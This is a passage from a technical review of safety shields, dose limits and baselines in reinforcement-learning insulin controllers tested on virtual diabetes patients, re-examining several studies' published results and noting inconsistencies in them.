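Kwon and colleagues conclude that safety learned on one patient often fails to carry over to others. Part of the loss may arise because the training patient was always number 001 of the age group, who may be easier to control than the rest. Results from Zhao and colleagues allow a rough check. They trained a separate policy for each of the 30 virtual patients in Simglucose, from which Kwon's patients also come. The three patients numbered 001 averaged 92.1% in range and the other 27 averaged 85.7%, a difference of 6.4 points even though every policy had trained on the patient it treated. The check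 is rough because Kwon's group changed the physiology (for instance, they doubled the rate of carbohydrate absorption in type 1) and Zhao's group developed their algorithm on adolescent 001, who scored 99.1%. Still, some of PPO-Lag's ten-point loss probably reflects harder patients.

The training limit was also loose. Under the published formula, a steady glucose of 60 mg/dL adds a penalty of 0.525 per step, and the limit is 100 per one-day episode. A policy could hold a patient at 60 mg/dL for almost 16 hours a day and still meet the limit, so meeting it was weak evidence of safety even for the training patient.

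### How much the predictive shield added

The predictive shield forecasts glucose for the policy's most likely doses and lowers the probability of the doses it flags. The table shows time in range for the new patients with the shield, and the change from the unshielded policy in brackets.

| Algorithm | Type 1 | Type 2, pump | Type 2, no pump |
|---|---|---|---|
| PPO-Lag | 85.6% (+8.05) | 93.0% (+14.15) | 81.8% (+4.46) |
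| CPO | 85.5% (+4.70) | 95.1% (+13.54) | 80.0% (+5.17) |
| RCPO | 86.5% (+6.90) | 84.3% (+12.73) | 80.3% (+0.93) |
| CRPO | 83.8% (+7.83) | 86.5% (+7.96) | 85.6% (+11.80) |
| TRPO-Lag | 82.7% (+5.79) | 81.4% (+4.13) | 73.4% (+0.67) |
| FOCOPS | 82.6% (+3.07) | 76.7% (+3.48) | 79.7% (+5.44) |
| CUP | 73.3% (−0.22) | 80.2% (+4.22) | 84.5% (+3.66) |
| PCPO | 35.1% (−0.14) | 43.6% (+2.00) | 45.1% (+2.92) |
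| Average change | +4.50 | +7.78 | +4.38 |

The gains of 13 to 14 points reported in the abstract for PPO-Lag and CPO are for type 2 diabetes with a pump, where the shield did best. In type 1, the same algorithms gained 8.05 and 4.70 points.

The text also gives an average gain of 6.08 points for type 1, but the eight rows average 4.50. Without CUP and PCPO, the two policies the shield did not help, the average is 6.06, so the published figure probably excludes them.

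Each result averages three training runs, and some results vary a lot between runs. Shielded RCPO in type 2 with a pump has a standard deviation of 10.5 points, almost as large as its gain. CRPO without a pump gains 11.80 points, but its standard deviation is exactly 0.00 on every measure. Three separate training runs would be very unlikely to produce that, so the result may come from a single run.

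The reported gain also varies within the paper. The main results imply that unshielded PPO-Lag had 77.5% of time in range in type 1, while an appendix gives 78.7% and a gain of 7.1 points. Another appendix repeats the comparison with patients who follow fewer of the recommendations, and averages over all three kinds of diabetes. At full compliance, which should match the main experiment, PPO-Lag gained 5.6 points, whereas its three gains in the table average 8.9. Across all eight algorithms, the average gain was 4.9 points at full compliance and 3.2 at both 75% and 50% compliance. Even these figures are probably too favorable, because Kwon and colleagues tried four penalty strengths for each algorithm and reported whichever gave the best time in range.

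A guard seems to raise an average policy's time in range by about 3 to 6 percentage points. Five points is 72 more minutes in range each day.

### What else is in the gain

The shield holds back insulin, calls for rescue carbohydrate, and acts against high glucose. A pump can't make a patient eat, so a designer who wants to put this shield on a pump needs to know the gain without the rescue meals. The published runs don't separate that gain from the effect of the meals.

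Rescue meals seem to make glucose more variable in some cases. In type 2 diabetes without a pump, the shield raised the coefficient of variation of glucose (its standard deviation divided by its mean) by 4 to 5 percentage points under PPO-Lag, RCPO and TRPO-Lag. Kwon and colleagues attribute the increase to the meals, which push glucose up suddenly.

The results also can't be attributed to the forecasts alone, because a fixed rule discourages larger boluses at normal glucose. That rule could prevent many overdoses by itself, and it needs almost no computation. Testing the fixed rules with the forecaster switched off would show what the neural network adds, but the paper doesn't report such a test.

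The shielded system also has more information than the policy alone. The policy receives 14 numbers describing the present moment, including the latest glucose reading, its trend, the active bolus insulin and the time to the next meal. The forecaster uses a longer history and fits its weights to the individual patient. A policy with the same history might have gained some of the extra points without the shield.

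The comparison may also understate the value of guards, because the simulator's built-in gates reject boluses when the glucose reading is below 70 mg/dL, even for the "unshielded" policies.

### A weak policy stays weak

PCPO kept type 1 patients' glucose in range about 35% of the time with or without the shield. The shield can only reweight the policy's own choices, so if the policy gives almost no probability to the right dose, penalising the alternatives may not make that dose likely enough to be chosen. PCPO's patients also had high glucose much of the time, and at high glucose the shield penalises every candidate dose equally.

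PCPO's time in range may even overstate how well it controlled glucose. Its unshielded evaluation took about 2 seconds of computing time, compared with about 10 for the other seven. The simulator stops a run at extreme glucose levels, so many of PCPO's runs may have ended early. If so, its score covers only the hours before the patient reached a critical level.

No run in this study uses standard pump therapy, so a proper four-arm comparison isn't possible, but one learned policy can serve as the reference for another. The figures below are for type 1 diabetes and come from the appendix.

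| | No shield | Predictive shield |
|---|---|---|
| PCPO | 34.6% | 34.9% |
| PPO-Lag | 78.7% | 85.8% |

Averaging over both orders, as before:

guard's credit = ½ × [(34.9 − 34.6) + (85.8 − 78.7)] = 3.7 points

policy's credit = ½ × [(78.7 − 34.6) + (85.8 − 34.9)] = 47.5 points

The shield accounts for 7% of the improvement. With CUP as the reference instead (74.4% without the shield, 74.9% with it), the same calculation attributes 3.8 of the 11.4 points, or 33%, to the shield. As with the invented figures earlier, a poor reference makes the policy appear responsible for nearly all of the improvement.

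Here the effects of the guard and the policy reinforce each other, whereas in those invented figures they overlapped. The shield adds 0.3 points to PCPO and 7.1 to PPO-Lag, so it helps most when the policy already proposes reasonable doses. This is a problem for anyone who hopes to use such a shield to protect against a badly trained policy.

### The rule-based shield

Kwon and colleagues also put each policy behind a shield that makes no forecasts. It applies the first of these rules that fits:

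- Below 70 mg/dL, it forces a rescue meal and blocks every bolus.
- Above 250 mg/dL with less than 2 units of active insulin, it forces a correction bolus.
- Below 100 mg/dL and falling, it blocks every bolus.

The next table gives results for new type 1 patients. The paper reports low and high events as percentages but doesn't make clear what they are percentages of. For unshielded PPO-Lag, the two event rates and time in range add up to only 94%, so the event rates can't be the percentages of time spent below and above range.

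| Policy | Shield | Time in range | Low events | High events | Risk index |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| PPO-Lag | None | 78.7% | 13.3% | 2.0% | 5.5 |
| PPO-Lag | Rule-based | 73.2% | 3.5% | 14.2% | 9.4 |
| PPO-Lag | Predictive | 85.8% | 4.0% | 2.4% | 3.9 |
| CPO | None | 81.7% | 12.4% | 0.3% | 4.8 |
| CPO | Rule-based | 82.7% | 1.8% | 7.1% | 6.0 |
| CPO | Predictive | 86.9% | 5.5% | 0.2% | 3.2 |
| Average of eight | None | 73.3% | 11.4% | 6.8% | 7.6 |
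| Average of eight | Rule-based | 70.5% | 2.9% | 15.4% | 10.0 |
| Average of eight | Predictive | 77.9% | 7.1% | 6.2% | 6.3 |

The rule-based shield was the safest by low events alone, with the fewest for all eight policies. But it also caused more high events, which raised the risk index of all eight policies above the unshielded level. Time in range fell for six of them. The predictive shield prevented fewer lows but lowered the average risk. It slightly increased high events for four of the eight policies, including PPO-Lag, although the paper's text states that it reduced them for every policy.

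Kwon and colleagues describe how the fixed rules can trigger one another. A forced bolus overshoots and causes a low, the low triggers a meal, and the meal raises glucose again. The rules as written suggest how this could escalate. Suppose the invented patient falls to 68 mg/dL. The shield orders 15 grams of carbohydrate, enough to raise her glucose by 75 mg/dL, but the food takes time to reach her blood. Five minutes later the reading is still below 70, so the rule fires again. The simulator allows this because it lifts its usual one-hour gap between meals during a low. Three such meals would raise her glucose by 225 mg/dL. If it then passes 250 and little bolus insulin is active, the shield forces a bolus and the cycle can begin again.

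The paper compares this shield to the low-glucose suspend in commercial pumps, but a low-glucose suspend only stops basal insulin. This shield can't change basal insulin, and it orders both food and boluses, so its poor results are weak evidence about ordinary suspension. Comparing it with the predictive shield doesn't isolate the value of forecasting either, because the predictive shield also calls for food at 60 mg/dL instead of 70, never forces a correction bolus, and discourages actions without forbidding them.

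Kwon and colleagues suggest that the rule-based shield can do better than the predictive shield when the policy is poor, as with CUP and PCPO. Their tables support this only for PCPO in type 2 diabetes without a pump, where time in range was 47.3% with the rule-based shield and 45.4% with the predictive one. In every other comparison for those two algorithms, the predictive shield had the higher time in range.

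### A guard that also teaches

Huang and colleagues used PPO, which PPO-Lag builds on, without a cost limit. They trained one policy for each of ten virtual adults and ten virtual children, for about 3.8 simulated years each, and tested each policy on the same patient over 100 separate days. The guarded version adds the group's planner and safety controller. The reference was standard therapy, with a fixed basal rate and calculated meal boluses. It received meal announcements 20 minutes ahead, while the learned policies had to infer meals.

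The paper's column for mild low glucose covers only 54 to 70 mg/dL, so the table below adds severe lows to that figure to give the usual time below range.

| | Below 70 mg/dL | 70–180 mg/dL | Above 180 mg/dL |
|---|---|---|---|
| Adults, standard therapy | 0.95% | 69.85% | 32.68% |
| Adults, PPO | 1.43% | 69.97% | 28.60% |
| Adults, PPO with planner and safety controller | 1.62% | 72.51% | 23.87% |
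| Children, standard therapy | 7.95% | 66.47% | 25.18% |
| Children, PPO | 3.51% | 53.17% | 43.32% |
| Children, PPO with planner and safety controller | 3.21% | 55.21% | 41.59% |

In adults, plain PPO beat standard therapy by 0.12 percentage points of time in range, and the guarded version added another 2.54, so nearly all of the improvement over standard therapy came from adding the guard. Time below 70 mg/dL rose from about 21 to 23 minutes a day. The gain came entirely from less time with high glucose, so the guard, though presented as a safety limiter, acted here mainly as a better dosing rule.

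Two of the adult rows don't add up to 100%, so the results warrant caution. Standard therapy totals 103.5% and the guarded policy 98.0%. The 2 points missing from the guarded policy's row are almost as large as the gain attributed to the guard.

Children spent 11 percentage points less time in range with the guarded policy than with standard therapy. Huang and colleagues write that the guarded policy was worse on every measure, but their table shows that it more than halved time below 70 mg/dL. This may be because children's glucose was high for more than 40% of the day, with or without the guard. The guard itself reduced time with low glucose by only 0.3 percentage points and time with high glucose by only 1.7.

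The significance tests also overstate the evidence for the benefit. The paper gives a p-value of 0.000016 for the total reward in adults, which is consistent with a test that treats all 1,000 simulated days as independent observations, although they come from only ten patients. The same test on the ten patient averages gives about 0.04 for adults and about the same for children. The guarded version did slightly worse than plain PPO in three of the ten adults and two of the ten children, although the paper claims it did better in every patient. One child accounts for 44% of the children's total gain.

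Huang and colleagues then tested one adult with irregular meals. On days with random snacks, time in range was 73.3% with plain PPO and 78.8% with the guard. They report that the guard reduced time below range from 26.17% to 20.56%, but those figures only make sense as time above range, since adding each to time in range gives nearly 100%. If so, time below range is the remainder, and the guard again increased it slightly, from 0.50% to 0.63%.

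### The correction factor

The safety controller multiplies the policy's dose by

factor = night factor × (current glucose / 112.5) × (current glucose / previous glucose)²

The night factor is 0.8 from 20:00 to 23:00 and 0.6 from midnight to 03:00. Below 54 mg/dL the controller sets the whole factor to zero. Some daytime values:

| Current glucose | Five minutes earlier | Factor |
|---|---|---|
| 53 mg/dL | 55 mg/dL | 0 |
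| 80 mg/dL | 85 mg/dL | 0.63 |
| 150 mg/dL | 165 mg/dL | 1.10 |
| 200 mg/dL | 190 mg/dL | 1.97 |
| 260 mg/dL | 250 mg/dL | 2.50 |

When glucose rises from 190 to 200 mg/dL, the rule almost doubles the dose. This helps explain how a safety layer could reduce high glucose without reducing lows. The guard can also cause an overdose itself, because the factor ignores insulin on board and can enlarge one dose after another while the earlier ones are still taking effect.

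In the third row, glucose is falling by 3 mg/dL per minute, and a straight-line forecast puts it at 60 mg/dL in half an hour. A predictive low-glucose suspend would stop the pump, but the correction factor increases the dose by 10% because it gives more weight to the current glucose level than to how fast it is falling.

This rule acts only when the planner rejects all 30 sequences. One passage counts any sequence that exceeds 250 mg/dL as unsafe, so a patient whose glucose is already very high could trigger the rule at every step. The planner also depends on a forecaster, which it may use once the forecaster's error for the next reading drops below 15 mg/dL. Even when glucose falls quickly, at 3 mg/dL per minute, it changes by only 15 mg/dL between readings, so apart from sensor noise, a forecaster that simply repeated the last reading could meet this requirement.

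The two PPO versions also differ in training. Once the forecaster qualifies, the guarded policy learns to imitate the doses that the planner and safety controller select, so it may propose better doses than plain PPO even with the guard off. The paper doesn't make clear whether the planner still ran during the final tests. The 2.54-point difference could therefore come from better training alone or from training and runtime protection together. Testing the finished policy with and without the planner would show how much runtime protection contributes.

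### A correction at every step

Zhao and colleagues use the same formula, but they apply it to every dose and stop insulin below 80 mg/dL instead of 54. Their design, which they call "proactive guidance + reactive correction", combines a training reward (the guidance) with this guard (the correction). The reward equals (1 − risk index/180)² in the normal range, half that outside it, and zero below 50 mg/dL. A reading of 60 earns 0.43 and a reading of 200 earns 0.44, so the reward penalizes a moderate low barely more than a moderate high.

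This guard changes almost every dose because the factor is rarely exactly 1. Even without a learned policy, it would act as a crude, hand-built feedback controller. If a constant dose of 0.05 units every three minutes (the invented patient's basal rate) replaced the policy, the guard would deliver 0.10 units at a steady 225 mg/dL, 0.04 at a steady 90, and nothing below 80.

The policy receives only the last hour of glucose readings. It has no record of the doses the guard changed, and neither the policy nor the guard tracks active insulin.

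Zhao and colleagues compare their guarded system's medians of 87.45% in range and 0.75% low with those of a PID controller that knew the carbohydrate content of meals (76.53% in range, 2.87% low). They also quote an earlier study's results for a learned policy trained with a different algorithm, SAC (72.68% in range, 0.73% low). That policy spent slightly less time low than the guarded system, so the comparison provides no evidence that the guard reduced lows. It doesn't rule out a reduction either, because the studies differ in algorithm, reward and meals.

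The guarded system had no severe lows, which the paper defines as readings below 50 mg/dL, in 300 simulated days of testing (ten per patient). Even if the days were independent, this result is compatible at the 95% level with a true rate of one severe low every 100 days.

The paper includes an experiment that removed ten adjustments to the PPO algorithm, such as limits on the size of each training update, but it did not remove the safety module. Without these adjustments, the policy failed to learn. The experiment used a single virtual patient because each combination took more than 21 hours to train.

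In place of that test, Zhao and colleagues describe one day for adolescent 001. They observe that insulin peaked about half an hour before breakfast, suggest that the policy had learned to anticipate the meal, and conclude that the system doesn't rely on the safety module alone. But they also state that the policy receives no information about the time of day, so it could anticipate breakfast only if the preceding hour of glucose readings indicated that a meal was coming. As a counterexample from the same day, the guard stopped insulin delivery around dinner because earlier doses had been too large and had driven the glucose reading down.

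### The results side by side

The last table lists these results alongside the two simulations described earlier, which tested insulin-on-board limits on conventional controllers. "Reference" means a simple or conventional controller. "Low glucose" means time below 70 mg/dL unless marked as events.

| Study and controller | In range, guard off | In range, guard on | Low, guard off | Low, guard on | Missing arms |
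|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Kwon and colleagues, PPO-Lag, type 1, predictive | 78.7% | 85.8% | 13.3% (events) | 4.0% (events) | Reference, with and without guard |
| Kwon and colleagues, PPO-Lag, type 1, rule-based | 78.7% | 73.2% | 13.3% (events) | 3.5% (events) | Reference, with and without guard |
| Kwon and colleagues, PPO-Lag, type 2 with pump, predictive | 80.1% | 93.6% | 6.2% (events) | 3.0% (events) | Reference, with and without guard |
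| Huang and colleagues, adults | 70.0% | 72.5% | 1.43% | 1.62% | Reference with guard; finished policy with guard off |
| Huang and colleagues, children | 53.2% | 55.2% | 3.51% | 3.21% | Reference with guard; finished policy with guard off |
| Zhao and colleagues, all ages (medians) | Not reported | 87.5% | Not reported | 0.75% | Reference with guard; learned policy without guard |
| Villa-Tamayo and colleagues, conventional controller | 83.8% | 92.7% | 2.1% | 0% | Learned policy, with and without guard |
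| Bertachi and colleagues, conventional controller, daytime | 90.9% | 92.1% | 5.3% | 0% | Learned policy, with and without guard |

Only comparisons within a row mean much, because the studies' test conditions differed. The virtual adults in Zhao and colleagues' study ate 290 to 400 grams of carbohydrate a day, while those in Huang and colleagues' study ate 180 grams. Kwon and colleagues tested their policy on patients it had not trained on, while in the other two learned systems every policy treated the patient it had trained on.

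The insulin-on-board limits on conventional controllers removed all measured time below range, but neither guard on a learned policy did. This does not show that conventional controllers are easier to guard, because the trials used different patients and meals, and the guards had different functions. The insulin-on-board limits could only hold insulin back, while the guards on the learned policies could also raise doses or call for food, and their designers chose them partly for their effect on time in range.

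None of the three learned systems was compared with standard therapy behind the same guard. Huang and colleagues could make this comparison by passing the calculated basal and meal doses through the planner before delivery. It would be even easier for Zhao and colleagues, since a constant basal rate behind the correction factor needs no training. If that controller also kept patients in range for more than 80% of the day, the learned policy would account for little of the result.

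## Dose limits built into simulators and action ranges

A policy tested with its guard switched off may still be unable to give certain dangerous doses. The simulator can block a dose, or the formula that converts the network's output into units of insulin can keep most doses small. A policy can also learn from records that contain mostly cautious doses. Papers often describe these limits as part of the task, in an appendix or in code. When the policy is then compared with and without the guard, these limits apply in both cases.

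### What "unshielded" means in one simulator

In the simulator of Kwon and colleagues, each recommendation has to pass a set of acceptance rules before the virtual patient receives any insulin. The rules apply to every run, including the ones labelled unshielded:

- no bolus while the sensor reads below 70 mg/dL
- no bolus until a set time has passed since the last one
- no more than eight boluses a day
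- no bolus above a maximum set for each patient

The policy can't change basal insulin either, so it can't cut off a patient's insulin completely. For type 1 diabetes, the simulator delivers about 0.011 units per hour for each kilogram of body weight, or 0.95 units per hour for the average virtual adult, who weighs 86 kg. It also adjusts each patient's physiology so that glucose should hold steady on basal insulin, at an average of about 140 mg/dL. A policy that never recommended anything would therefore leave a fasting patient in range.

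The waiting time and the daily cap loosely limit insulin on board. Suppose the largest bolus is 10 units, the wait is one hour, and the active insulin from each bolus declines linearly to zero over four hours. If a policy requests the maximum every five minutes, the simulator accepts one bolus an hour, and active bolus insulin peaks at 10 × (1 + 0.75 + 0.5 + 0.25) = 25 units. It would peak at 245 units if the simulator accepted every request, so the two rules cut the worst overdose by about nine-tenths before any shield acts. They don't make a bad policy safe, because 25 units could still kill the patient.

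The simulator's first rule already blocks every bolus that either shield's low-glucose rule would block, so at those readings a shield can only change what the patient eats. Removing the low-glucose rule from either shield would show no effect, as with the redundant dose cap in the earlier example.

What Kwon and colleagues measured is therefore the gain from adding a second guard to a first. Let U be a policy's result with no limits at all, B its "unshielded" result and S its shielded result. Then

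total effect of the guards = S − U = (S − B) + (B − U)

The paper reports that adding the safety layer raises time in range in type 1 diabetes by an average of 4.5 points over the policy with the acceptance rules alone. It doesn't measure how the policy performs without those rules, so the baseline result includes any effect of the rules as well as the policy's own performance.

The size of B − U is hard to guess. The rules probably reduce lows, but refusing a ninth bolus could leave glucose high, so time in range could rise or fall. Despite the rules, the unshielded policies still caused many lows, since a bolus given at 100 mg/dL passes the first rule and can cause a low later. PCPO, the weakest policy, kept glucose in range only about a third of the time. That might be no better than basal insulin alone, and a run with no boluses would show whether it is.

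The rules are reasonable because Kwon and colleagues model decision support, in which a person reads each recommendation and can refuse it. Few people would inject insulin with a glucose level of 65 mg/dL. B is the right baseline for that use. If a pump acted on the same policy automatically, nobody could refuse a dose, so the designer would have to build the rules into the pump.

The paper's text doesn't fully specify the rules, so a reader has to check the code. One passage gives the waiting time as 60 minutes and another as a window specific to each patient. The reward also includes a small penalty for boluses less than 30 minutes apart. If the simulator refuses all such boluses, the penalty has no effect unless it also applies to refused requests.

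Anyone could also measure B − U by switching off the acceptance rules, which are in one file of the code, step.py, and rerunning the trained policies. But one of the policy's inputs is the day's bolus count divided by eight. After a ninth bolus, that input would rise above 1, which never happened in training.

### From a network's output to units of insulin

A policy's network often outputs a number between −1 and 1, and a formula converts it into insulin. Huang and colleagues use

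rate = 5 × exp(4 × (a − 1)) units per minute

where a is the network's output. The table compares this formula with a straight line that has the same maximum.

| a | Exponential, U/min | Exponential, units in 5 minutes | Straight line, units in 5 minutes |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 5 | 25 | 25 |
| 0.5 | 0.68 | 3.4 | 18.8 |
| 0 | 0.092 | 0.46 | 12.5 |
| −0.5 | 0.012 | 0.062 | 6.3 |
| −1 | 0.0017 | 0.0084 | 0 |

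The formula's 25-unit cap barely limits the dose. The hypothetical patient needs 45 units in a whole day, and 25 units would lower her glucose by a calculated 1,250 mg/dL.

The shape of the curve matters more. About 60% of the possible outputs give 1 unit or less in five minutes with the exponential, compared with 4% with the straight line. If an untrained network's outputs cluster around zero, its typical dose is 0.46 units under the exponential and 12.5 under the straight line. Even 0.46 units every five minutes is 5.5 times the invented patient's basal rate, so early training would still be dangerous for a real person. But the exponential makes it much less dangerous than the straight line would, regardless of the reward or the safety controller.

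The curve also never reaches zero. At a = −1 the pump still gives 0.1 units per hour, a tenth of the invented patient's basal rate, so the policy can't suspend insulin by itself.

Huang and colleagues define this formula as part of the task before they introduce the safety controller. Plain PPO and the guarded version both use it, so comparing their results can't isolate its effect.

The simulated pump may add a further limit. This formula allows up to 300 units per hour, but Ly and colleagues give 30 units per hour as the highest basal rate on Insulet's Omnipod DASH. Huang and colleagues use the simulator's model of an Insulet pump. If that model enforced the real pump's limit, every output above about 0.42 would produce the same 2.5 units in five minutes. *Action Space*, a documentation page for the glucose-control environment GlucoEnv, ties the dose range to the chosen pump but leaves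 the numbers for a later update.

The order of the steps also matters. In the safety controller of Huang and colleagues, the correction factor is zero below 54 mg/dL. The paper describes the factor as modifying the learned agent's output, which it elsewhere calls a. Suppose the invented patient is at 50 mg/dL and the policy outputs −0.43, which corresponds to her basal rate of 1 unit per hour. Multiplying the dose by zero stops the pump, but multiplying a by zero gives a = 0, and the pump delivers 5.5 units per hour despite her severe low glucose. The first reading is almost certainly intended, but a programmer working from the text could implement the second.

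Fox and colleagues' network also outputs a number between −1 and 1, but they made it easy to give no insulin by mapping every negative value to zero. Positive values scale up to 43.2 times the patient's basal rate. If both rates cover the same five minutes, the invented patient's cap is 43.2 × 0.083 = 3.6 units. That would cover a meal with 36 grams of carbohydrate, which fits their stated aim of allowing roughly a normal meal bolus.

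Unlike the exponential range, this one suspends the pump for any output in the lower half, so the policy doesn't have to learn a precise value to stop insulin. The cap also depends on the patient's basal rate. A child with a basal rate of 0.3 units per hour could get at most about 1.1 units per step, whereas the exponential formula allows 25 units for children and adults alike. Fox and colleagues present the range as a way to encourage safer policies, but like any cap on a single dose, it doesn't prevent doses from stacking.

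Some policies choose from a fixed list of doses instead. Fox and colleagues first tried such a method but found it impractical, because the list had to cover the range of doses used over a day, and a large dose picked at the wrong moment during exploration can be dangerous.

The spacing of doses in an action list can also change how strict a guard is. Kwon and colleagues' predictive shield penalises all but the two lowest bolus levels when glucose is normal. If the largest bolus is 10 units and there are 11 evenly spaced levels, the two lowest are 0 and 1 unit. With six levels, they are 0 and 2 units, so the same rule allows twice as much insulin without a penalty.

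### Caution learned from recorded doses

In *offline reinforcement learning*, a program learns from a fixed record of another controller's decisions, without trying doses of its own during training. Emerson, Guy and McConville (2022) tested three such methods on the 30 virtual patients in *Offline Reinforcement Learning for Safer Blood Glucose Control*. According to Huang and colleagues, a PID controller produced the training data. The offline methods raised time in range from 61.6% for the strongest baseline to 65.3%, without more low glucose events, and used less than a tenth of the data that online learning needed.

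The policy in this study sets only basal insulin. The code, *offline glucose*, has one function for calculating boluses and another for PID actions, which suggests that a formula supplies the meal doses. In Simglucose's reinforcement-learning interface, by contrast, Xie has the policy output a single basal rate, with the aim of controlling glucose without boluses. A "basal" policy there may control all the insulin the patient gets.

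Offline methods need to keep a policy close to the recorded doses, because the records can't correct a mistaken estimate for a dose nobody gave. Suppose the records at 220 mg/dL contain only doses from 0.1 to 0.3 units, and the estimated value of a dose rises from −20 at 0.1 units to −12 at 0.3. A network that extends this trend linearly values a 3-unit dose at +96 and ranks it above every recorded dose. In online training, trying 3 units in the simulator would soon correct the estimate.

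The three methods deal with this differently. BCQ trains a second network to generate doses like those in the data, adjusts them slightly, and lets the policy choose among them. CQL lowers the estimated value of doses that don't appear in the data for a given situation and raises the value of those that do. TD3-BC subtracts a penalty for departing from the recorded dose. For each recorded situation, it looks for the dose d that maximises

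λ × value(d) − (d − recorded dose)²

Here λ sets the weight of the estimated value relative to imitation. If λ × value(d) rises by 0.5 for each extra unit and the recorded dose was 0.2 units, the best dose is 0.2 + 0.5/2 = 0.45 units. Doubling λ raises the best dose to 0.7 units. With λ at zero, the policy copies the controller that produced the data.

A controller's conservative dosing can carry over to the policy this way. If the PID controller never gave more than 0.1 units when glucose was at 90 mg/dL and falling, the offline policy will rarely propose much more in that situation. This may partly explain why Emerson and colleagues found no increase in lows, since their methods discourage doses far from those in the record. The controller's faults can also carry over, and Emerson and colleagues note that PID controllers tend to give too much insulin after meals.

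The data can also contain a guard's decisions. Suppose a controller proposes 2 units, its guard blocks them, and the pump logs a dose of zero. A policy trained on delivered doses learns to give zero in that situation. Researchers who then test the policy without any guard find that it behaves well and credit the learning algorithm, although the caution came from a rule that an engineer wrote. They are partly right, because the policy has learned the caution and keeps it if the guard fails.

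The caution a policy learns from its training data is less dependable than a runtime guard because it holds only in situations that resemble the data. If the controller that produced the data rarely let glucose fall below 60 mg/dL, the policy has few examples from that range and little basis for choosing a dose at 50 mg/dL. A threshold rule stops insulin at 50 mg/dL even if the data include no such case.

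Data preparation can also create a dose limit. *Patient-specific deep offline artificial pancreas for blood glucose regulation* applies BCQ and TD3-BC to pump records from six people. Its code caps insulin at 90 milliunits per minute (5.4 units per hour), which the paper reports as the highest rate in the dataset. At that rate, a pump would need 67 minutes to deliver a 6-unit meal bolus. The six people almost certainly received insulin faster than that, because the paper assumes an ordinary bolus takes ten minutes, and 6 units in ten minutes is 600 milliunits per minute.

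The cap is probably this low because the paper smooths the records and keeps one value per hour. Averaged over an hour, the 6-unit bolus becomes 100 milliunits per minute, close to the cap. If the cap does come from the smoothed data, then data processing made it much stricter than the treatment the patients received.

According to a later passage, the policies could use up to twice the highest recorded rate, so the final cap may have been 90 or 180 milliunits per minute. The paper also reports that the policies' doses seldom reached the maximum, which suggests that the cap rarely changed the final doses, although a percentage would be more informative.

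### Limits and stopping rules compared

The dose figures in the table are for the invented patient. A run is one continuous simulation.

| Study | What the policy sets | Limits on the dose | When a run ends | Training penalty |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Fox and colleagues | All insulin, every 5 minutes | 0 to 3.6 units per step | Glucose below 10 or above 1,000 mg/dL | 100,000 for ending early |
| Emerson and colleagues | Basal, every 3 minutes | Training favours doses close to the data | Glucose below 10 or above 1,000 mg/dL | 100,000 for ending early |
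| Kwon and colleagues | Boluses and meals | Patient-specific maximum, waiting time, eight boluses a day, none below 70 mg/dL | Glucose below 10 or above 600 mg/dL | 2 for each step left |
| Huang and colleagues | All insulin, every 5 minutes | 0.0084 to 25 units per step | Glucose below 40 mg/dL | 15 for ending early |
| *Patient-specific deep offline artificial pancreas* | All insulin | At most 5.4 or 10.8 units per hour | After one month | 10 for each step outside 80–180 mg/dL |

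These limits don't become steadily stricter or looser over time. The 2020 study has a much lower cap than the 2026 study by Huang and colleagues, and the other two 2026 papers limit insulin in ways that can't be reduced to a single maximum dose. A difference in time below range between any two rows could come from the dose limits as easily as from the learning algorithms.

The stopping rules also affect how much low glucose a run records. If an overdose makes glucose fall by 3 mg/dL per minute, it drops from 70 to 40 mg/dL in ten minutes and to 10 mg/dL in twenty. With the same policy and overdose, the run of Huang and colleagues would record ten minutes of low glucose before ending, and the run of Kwon and colleagues would record twenty.

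If simulated glucose falls to 25 mg/dL, the run ends under a limit of 40 mg/dL. Under a limit of 10 mg/dL, the run continues, and if glucose recovers, the fall counts as an ordinary stretch of low glucose, even though a real person could lose consciousness or die. A claim that no run ended early is therefore stronger evidence of safety when the limit is 40 mg/dL than when it is 10 mg/dL.

### What a paper has to disclose

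To interpret an "unguarded" baseline, a reader needs to know:

- which insulin the policy controls, and what supplies the rest
- the formula from network output to dose, with its units, its minimum and maximum for each patient, and the list of doses if there is one
- every rule by which the simulator or pump model can change or refuse a dose, and how often each rule did so in the baseline runs
- whether the reference controller worked under the same limits
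- the stopping rule, and how many runs it ended
- for offline learning, which controller and guards produced the data, whether the record holds proposed or delivered doses, and how smoothing changed them
- how the researchers chose the trained networks they report

The fourth item matters for Fox and colleagues, who report that total time with low glucose fell from 4,610 days under baseline controllers to 6 days under their learned policies. If the baseline controllers could give larger doses than the learned policies, the cap accounts for some of that difference. The last item matters because they used validation data and repeated training runs to find networks that behaved safely. That is sensible practice, but the result describes the selected networks, not the typical outcome of a training run.

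Refused doses are easy to count. The simulator of Kwon and colleagues already reports boluses it blocks for coming too soon after the last one, so a researcher only has to add them up. An "unshielded" baseline is close to unshielded if the simulator refused two boluses in a week, but if it refused forty a day, the policy depends heavily on the simulator's rules.

Testing two untrained policies, one that always gives the smallest possible dose and one that picks doses at random from the full range, would show how much protection the environment itself provides. If random doses rarely cause hypoglycemia in a simulator, a trained policy's short time below range there is weak evidence that it has learned to avoid hypoglycemia. The evidence is much stronger if random doses kill most of the virtual patients within hours.

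## Policies trained behind a guard, and guards fed wrong data

A guard that is active during training affects what the policy learns as well as the doses the patient receives. The policy can learn to rely on the guard even though nobody designed it to.

### What a policy learns from a blocked dose

Lops, Ramdan and colleagues, in *Bridging Clinical Knowledge and Reinforcement Learning in Automated Insulin Delivery*, trained a PPO policy behind a guard in Simglucose. Every three minutes the policy proposes an infusion rate between 0 and 2 units per minute, and the guard applies these rules:

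- below 90 mg/dL, it stops insulin
- from 90 to 110 mg/dL, it caps the rate at 0.02 units per minute
- from one step to the next, it lets the rate change by at most 0.03 units per minute
- for half an hour after a reading below 70 mg/dL, it caps the rate at 0.10 units per minute

Suppose glucose is 200 mg/dL and the pump has just run at 0.05 units per minute. The guard allows at most 0.08. Whether the policy proposes 0.08 or 2.00, the pump delivers 0.24 units over three minutes, and the resulting glucose and reward are the same. Because training compares rewards, it does not steer the policy toward the smaller proposal. With the guard off, a proposal of 2.00 would deliver 6 units in three minutes, enough to lower the invented patient's glucose by 300 mg/dL.

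The reward does not discourage such proposals, because it subtracts 30 times the delivered infusion rate rather than the proposed one. A proposal of 2.00 therefore lowers the reward by 2.4 points, the same as a proposal of 0.08. If the penalty used the proposed rate, a proposal of 2.00 would lower the reward by 60 points.

The guard sets every proposed rate to zero below 90 mg/dL, so the policy learns nothing about dosing in that range. The network still outputs a rate at 85 mg/dL, but that rate mostly reflects what it learned at higher readings.

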